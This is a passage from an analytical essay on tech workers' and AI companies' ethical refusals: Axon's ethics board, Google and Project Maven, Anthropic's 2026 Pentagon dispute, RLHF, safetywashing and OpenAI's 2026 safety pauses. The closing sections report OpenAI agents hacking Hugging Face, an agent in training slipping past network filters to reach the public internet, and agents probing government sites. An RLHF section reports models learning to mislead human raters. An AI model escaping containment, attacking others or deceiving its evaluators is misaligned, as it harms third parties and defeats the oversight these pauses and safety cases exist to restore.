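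Suppliers came under more pressure after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Over four days in June, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. In 2023, IBM took a British government contract for a system that included face matching, and said the system was not the general-purpose kind it had stopped selling.

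These pauses left the market to companies that specialised in facial recognition. One of them, Clearview AI, built a database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. About 600 police agencies used its service in early 2020, and the company claimed more than 3,000 the following year.

Police in Edmonton also found other suppliers. Some employees had used Clearview, which came to light only after a data breach, and Jill Clayton, Alberta's privacy commissioner at the time, said the force had not been forthcoming about it. Clearview then stopped offering its service in Canada, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. The force later bought software from NEC to search its mugshots, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. Suppliers of software that searches stored photographs were easy to replace. Suppliers of body cameras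 were apparently harder to replace, and two companies' restraint had kept face recognition on those cameras out of ordinary use.

Bans have had mixed success. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders rose. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with looser rules the same year. San Francisco's ban lasted longer, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that its police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. This is a loophole, but without a ban, a large police force would probably run far more than five searches in about five years.

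### A threat that works once

Axon could overrule its ethics board, so the members' influence depended partly on the embarrassment they could cause by leaving. Their threat to resign was believable because they had other careers and earned at most $15,000 a year from Axon. An employee with a large salary and shares would find it harder to convince managers that they would quit. The threat still did not stop Smith, who may have doubted that so many members would resign or decided that the drone plan was worth losing them.

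Resigning worked better than pleading had, but the members could do it only once. They could still criticise Axon in public, as Friedman did over Edmonton, but they no longer saw its plans early or had any right to be consulted. Axon could also choose new advisers who were less likely to resign. Staying might not have preserved the members' influence either, because if they had accepted a broken promise about armed drones, Axon would have had little reason to take their next objection seriously.

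Better terms might have made the threat of resignation stronger. The former members could publish their reasons for opposing ION only because Axon had already announced its drones. If Axon had developed them quietly, the non-disclosure agreements would have prevented the members from explaining why they left. Other advisers could insist from the start on the right to publish their reasons for resigning. They could also ask the company to commit to not resuming a paused product until an outside body has checked the agreed conditions. Ryan Calo, one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", because a company can put profit ahead of non-binding advice.

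Even with better terms, the nine would still have been part-time advisers, and Axon could have lost all of them without delaying a product. Engineers can do an employer more damage by refusing to work on a project, especially if the company can't easily replace them.

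## Refusing military work: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

In 2018 staff protests pushed Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude was running inside Maven, refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replaced both companies. Google has since dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon business. The backlash led OpenAI to tighten the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract.

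### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The software flags objects such as vehicles and buildings for a person to check. Google began supplying AI tools that year, but most of its employees learned of the contract only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. The company described the work as non-offensive, but many of its engineers were not reassured, because software that identifies vehicles in video can also help people decide what to bomb.

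More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They also anticipated the replaceability argument, writing that the work was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were also involved. They were partly concerned about Google's reputation and its users' trust, which the company could lose even if the Pentagon had other suppliers. About a dozen employees resigned.

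On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so the company had ruled out some military work but not all of it.

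The immediate cost to Google was small. It valued the contract at $9 million, although leaked emails showed that executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year. In October 2018 the company also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

The Pentagon had nine months' notice and plenty of willing suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the armed forces, took over a central part of Maven, and Amazon and Microsoft won some of the work. In 2024 Palantir received a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. Nobody has shown how much Google's departure slowed the programme, if it did at all.

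Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 the company won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help governments protect national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no particular use.

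Staff won the pledge when Google badly needed AI engineers and feared losing them. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and by 2025 staff had less power. Still, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* suggests that AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon in 2026 may have feared a revolt like the one at Google in 2018.

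### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 hoping to build advanced AI more safely, chose to work with the military. In late 2024 it became the first major AI developer to agree to work on classified American military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. It had an early advantage because one partner, Amazon, already ran cloud servers approved for secret material, and another, Palantir, offered Claude on systems that military and spy agencies used.

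According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using versions of Claude made for national security work in March 2025, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users to do things it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

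On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with the large amounts of location, browsing and financial data that agencies can legally buy about Americans. On weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. That objection would weaken as models improved. Axon's board had similarly left open the possibility of using face recognition once the software became accurate enough.

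In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

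Hegseth made two threats that were hard to reconcile. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel the company to supply Claude because national security depended on it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

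At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that night. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that day about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

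The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. A defence official told The Washington Post, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile, and that Amodei had replied, in effect, that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Whoever is right, a commander has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier's permission in an emergency. That is a reason to buy from someone else, as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, pointed out, but it doesn't explain why the government tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

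### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted the condition that Anthropic had refused. Its contract with the Pentagon, excerpted in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it still has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automating high-stakes decisions about people, as in "social credit" systems.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
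|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military uses allowed, with two bans | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance; Anthropic also sought a ban on bulk collection of public data | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
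| Spy agencies | Some intelligence work allowed | From March, Pentagon intelligence agencies need a new agreement |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud servers and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI's weapons clause mostly forbids what Pentagon policy already forbids, so a looser policy could weaken the clause. OpenAI answers that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two signed it. The published extracts give a date for only one of those policies, the directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to revise. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but Anthropic's wording would not have depended on a court doing so.

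OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It runs its models on cloud servers with its own filters, which it says can detect forbidden uses. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which makes its cloud models unlikely to steer a drone. A model in a data centre could still help choose targets for a connected weapon. Anthropic had no comparable controls. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Anthropic's limits were clearer, but OpenAI had, in principle, more ways to notice a breach. No public evidence shows how well OpenAI's filters work on classified systems.

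The surveillance clause changed within days. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* pointed out that the original wording covered only private information and not the purchased data that worried Anthropic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and that enough ChatGPT users switched to Claude to put it at the top of Apple's App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to rework the contract and admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the new wording on 3 March, before the two sides had formally signed it.

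The amendment names purchased personal data, so it closes much of the gap. But it bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so people could still dispute whether it covers an agency that gathers Americans' data while looking for something else. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the update dealt with legitimate questions about legal surveillance, but that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

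OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, replies in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Anthropic also assumed it was free to walk away. The threat to leave gives OpenAI less leverage if the government can punish a supplier for leaving.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticising them in public. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. It kept negotiating with Anthropic after imposing the label, and the government was still discussing how to use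 Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

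The law Lin considered covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that good intentions made no difference under the wider definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic could build new restrictions into the next one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deception or subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

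The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The timing supports this, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance. But Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", which supports Lin's view. Both motives probably contributed, and the refusal alone might have led only to a cancelled contract.

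On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it. Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling against the broader measures remained in effect after the September decision.

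### Claude, Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Claude was still running on military systems because of the six-month phase-out. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's models in the first strikes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

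One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

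Claude's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that Maven included Claude and that the military used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. But no public evidence shows that Claude processed information about the school or suggested it as a target. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Anthropic would therefore also struggle to find out whether anyone had crossed its red lines.

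Those red lines would not have prevented Claude's use in the bombing of Iran. If officers approved each strike, Claude was not running an autonomous weapon, and the surveillance ban protects only Americans. Google's old pledge against technology that directly facilitates injury would arguably have ruled out the same work. By setting narrower limits, Anthropic stayed useful to the Pentagon and gained some influence over two extreme uses, but it also took part in ordinary warfare.

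### How replaceable were they?

Both cases seem to support the claim that someone else will do the work. Palantir and others took Google's place, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic also had a keener rival, much like the one in Williams's story of George. Before the break, a source told Axios that Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification.

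Replacing Claude took the Pentagon much longer than signing a contract. In February, Claude was the only leading AI model on the military's classified systems. More than three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, which had left Maven, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work by October. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned.

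This delay caused the Pentagon trouble and probably cost it money, but it did little to reduce the military's use of AI, because the military kept using Claude until other models were ready. A supplier could cause a real interruption by withdrawing at once, but Anthropic had promised not to, and Trump had threatened it with criminal consequences if it failed to cooperate.

Anthropic's earlier decision to take part may have had a larger effect on speed. OpenAI, its main rival, says it had held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Classified users therefore had Claude, a leading model, for a year or more before OpenAI agreed to supply one. If Anthropic had stayed out, another company might have supplied a model sooner, so nobody can say how much of that year to count as acceleration. The head start also gave Anthropic most of its bargaining power, because the Pentagon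 could not easily do without Claude.

The best-documented benefit of Anthropic's refusal is the change to OpenAI's surveillance clause. The wording before and after is public, and Axios attributes the change to the backlash. The public had learned from Anthropic's dispute why purchased data mattered, so OpenAI probably would not have made the same amendment if Anthropic had quietly signed. However, OpenAI did not change its weapons clause, and outsiders cannot check whether the new surveillance terms have changed what the military does. Treaty talks on autonomous weapons have stalled, so such contracts are among the few written limits on military AI, and the two parties can rewrite them in private.

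The evidence of staff support is weaker for Anthropic than for Google, where thousands of signatures and a dozen resignations preceded the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic's employees backed Amodei but gives no numbers, and it only speculates that the stance could help recruitment. In court, 38 people who work on AI at major companies supported Anthropic, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. They were defending the right to object, so their support does not show that they agreed with Anthropic's red lines.

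Google lost little by leaving Maven and later won Pentagon work again. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about the label. Lin's rulings prevented the worst of this, and in November the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

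The difference in consequences had more to do with the government than with the refusals. Google rejected the whole of Maven, while Anthropic rejected two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaces Anthropic will now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get a better surveillance clause, but unless the full court reverses the ruling, it may also have made that clause more dangerous for OpenAI to enforce.

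## OpenAI and safety research that improves products

OpenAI, which took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that was supposed to be safer than its rivals. In May 2015, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so someone other than Google should do it first. Altman's argument was the same as the older chemist's advice to George, with Google as the keener rival. It has the same gap, because Google kept its own laboratories and now also had a well-funded competitor. By 2019 OpenAI had created a profit-seeking arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

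### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that was meant to limit the danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

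Few companies have ever promised to give up a race on stated terms, but OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough for the promise to apply. If two companies made the same promise and each thought the other reckless, neither would have to stop. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so the promise could apply only if OpenAI failed at that aim.

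OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. Earlier that year, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI's structure encouraged good behaviour.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, does not include the clause, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman did not say that the new principles repealed the charter, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This promise is looser, with no trigger and no commitment to let anyone else win. OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in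 its tax filings, according to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). A mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but the clause was a specific promise that would have required a large sacrifice to keep.

### How human feedback trains a model

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. This teaches it a great deal but does not make it do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests instead.

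Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of what it does. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, a central problem in AI safety. In one test, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between short video clips.

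OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the model wrote several answers to each request and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score a and b, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

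1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to the version that had imitated the contractors. Without it, training tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

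Ouyang and colleagues reported the results in 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the model should use only the information in the request, InstructGPT made things up about half as often. The same training had made the model more honest and much easier to sell. For the largest model, it took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the customers they had in mind.

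### Did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it with nearly the same method. By one estimate it had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft and Google hurried to release competing chatbots. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had sped up AI about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. Habryka also feared that a race between two of the world's largest companies would make AI harder to regulate.

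Christiano, who had led much of the work on RLHF at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, defended that work in January 2023. He argued that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, which he believed people would soon have found out anyway. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

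In defense of RLHF research, Christiano thought that researchers had to solve simple problems before they could make progress on hard ones. More ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques as RLHF. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. But Christiano conceded that the ambitious methods had needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected, so researchers could have worked on other things and waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He also thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models was stronger than the case against RLHF itself.

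The two came closer to agreement when they compared figures. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. With the invented values used earlier (a 20% risk, and 2 points of added risk for each lost year), losing four weeks would add about 0.15 points of risk and losing 16 weeks about 0.6. RLHF would then have to remove between 1% and 3% of the total risk to offset this. That would be easy to achieve if RLHF is a real step towards controlling very capable systems. But if others would have developed RLHF before long, as Christiano argued, he can claim credit only for bringing its safety benefits forward.

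Later research gives reason to doubt the size of those benefits. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people with limited time to check a model's answers to difficult reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people more often accepted its wrong answers as right. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so their approval can become a misleading measure of how good the answers are.

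### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked how much of what researchers measure as safety is just general capability. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into one capability score for each model. They then measured the correlation between each safety test and that score. A correlation of 1 means that the safety test and the capability score rank the models in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

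Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement had correlations of about 0.8 with capability. Scores on social bias tests correlated only weakly with capability, and more capable models were less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues call the presentation of ordinary capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They want safety researchers to focus on properties that do not improve by themselves as models get better.

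These correlations affect how much safety a participant can claim to have added, though they do not show that safety research speeds up capabilities. A more truthful model may well be safer, but if the next, larger model would have been more truthful anyway, the safety team did not cause the improvement.

Some safety work makes products worse or more expensive to run. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the computing cost of running them. Customers gain little from much of this work, so a company that cared only about sales would probably do less of it. That makes an employee who insists on it harder to replace than one who makes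 the chatbot more polite.

In *AI Safety*, the computer scientist Deepak P. (2024) makes a different charge, closer to legitimation. He argues that governments and large companies define safety so narrowly that an opaque system can count as safe even if it discriminates against job applicants or sets unfair wages. The label, he says, gives harmful AI a respectable "veneer". His evidence that this has already influenced regulation is weak, since it rests mostly on a change of wording in descriptions of the European Union's AI law. But low-tar cigarettes show that a safety label can make a harmful product seem respectable.

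### The doomed climber

Even safety work that does nothing for sales might do harm. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They apply the same reasoning to AI, from four premises:

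1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at the first failure.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to all safety measures, because sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

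An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that safety needs precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety keeps pace with danger, a brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster, and the later the lapse happens, the worse the disaster will be.

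Other critics accept that safety makes the first failure worse but deny that the first failure is the one that matters. A bigger failure might teach people more, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. Or suppose that a terrorist plans to bomb a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful bombing worse, but we should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that AI resembles it, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more money and may bring about the final disaster sooner, which is a more general version of the charge against RLHF.

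A third group would limit the damage, like a net under the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and sometimes impossible, as with death. They accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth installing, since the climber could also grab them on the way down.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the climber continuing up until she falls. Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose that a failure in the first year would do 1.2 units of damage, that this figure grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures cut the yearly chance of a first failure from 40% to 30%.

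| When development stops | Expected damage without safety measures | Expected damage with them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| After five years | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| After three years | 1.07 | 0.92 |

The safety measures do harm if development never stops, as the philosophers say, but they help if it stops within about six years, because there is then a fair chance of never failing. So people who expect a coordinated pause have a good reason to support safety work until it comes. The argument is most troubling for those who think nothing will ever stop AI development, a belief that is also the usual reason for joining a developer.

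The kind of safety measure also matters. A safeguard that hides small failures lets a company carry on until it has a large one. Monitoring can have the opposite effect if it reveals small failures early and the company is willing to stop when it sees them.

### The team that was promised a fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's research had little immediate commercial use, so the promise was a fair test of whether people inside a developer could direct its resources towards safety.

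The team published some useful work, including experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one. But Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to its 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company.

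Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. When journalists revealed such agreements in May, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. By August Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the staff working on AI's long-term dangers had left. Miles Brundage, who had resigned from Axon's board two years earlier, left OpenAI in October.

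The departures helped former staff win the right to criticise OpenAI and made the broken promise public, but they did not recover the computing power. Objecting inside the company had also failed, even though the objections came from the chief scientist and concerned a written commitment. The staff who left could not have been certain of this outcome in 2023, and joining the team was a reasonable bet. But a promise of resources is worth much more to a safety team if someone outside the company can check whether it is kept.

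### The pauses of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI did interrupt its own work for the sake of safety, several times in a few months.

| 2026 | What OpenAI paused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use online tools | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI company |
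| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold | The hack, and early signs that its Astra model could be a critical cybersecurity risk |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the public internet |

OpenAI said in August that the new precautions had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards OpenAI would use to release the model anyway.

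The September pause was broader. During a training exercise, an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network's filters and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

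A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In this instance the safety case was wrong, but it stated its assumptions, so OpenAI could see which one had failed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company had introduced them by November, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

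Like the biologists of 1974, OpenAI set conditions for ending its halt. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Unlike the biologists, it stopped alone and judged for itself when the conditions were met. The pause lasted 11 days, which is within Christiano's estimated range for how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. It probably delayed the field by less than 11 days, because OpenAI's competitors kept working.

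Safety staff deserve some of the credit for these pauses. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for pacing, a term coined by the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang. A company also needs people who can investigate an escape and repair the controls. But the Superalignment team had asked for resources before anything had visibly gone wrong, and OpenAI acted in 2026 only after its agents had attacked other companies, when it was also under pressure from lawmakers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

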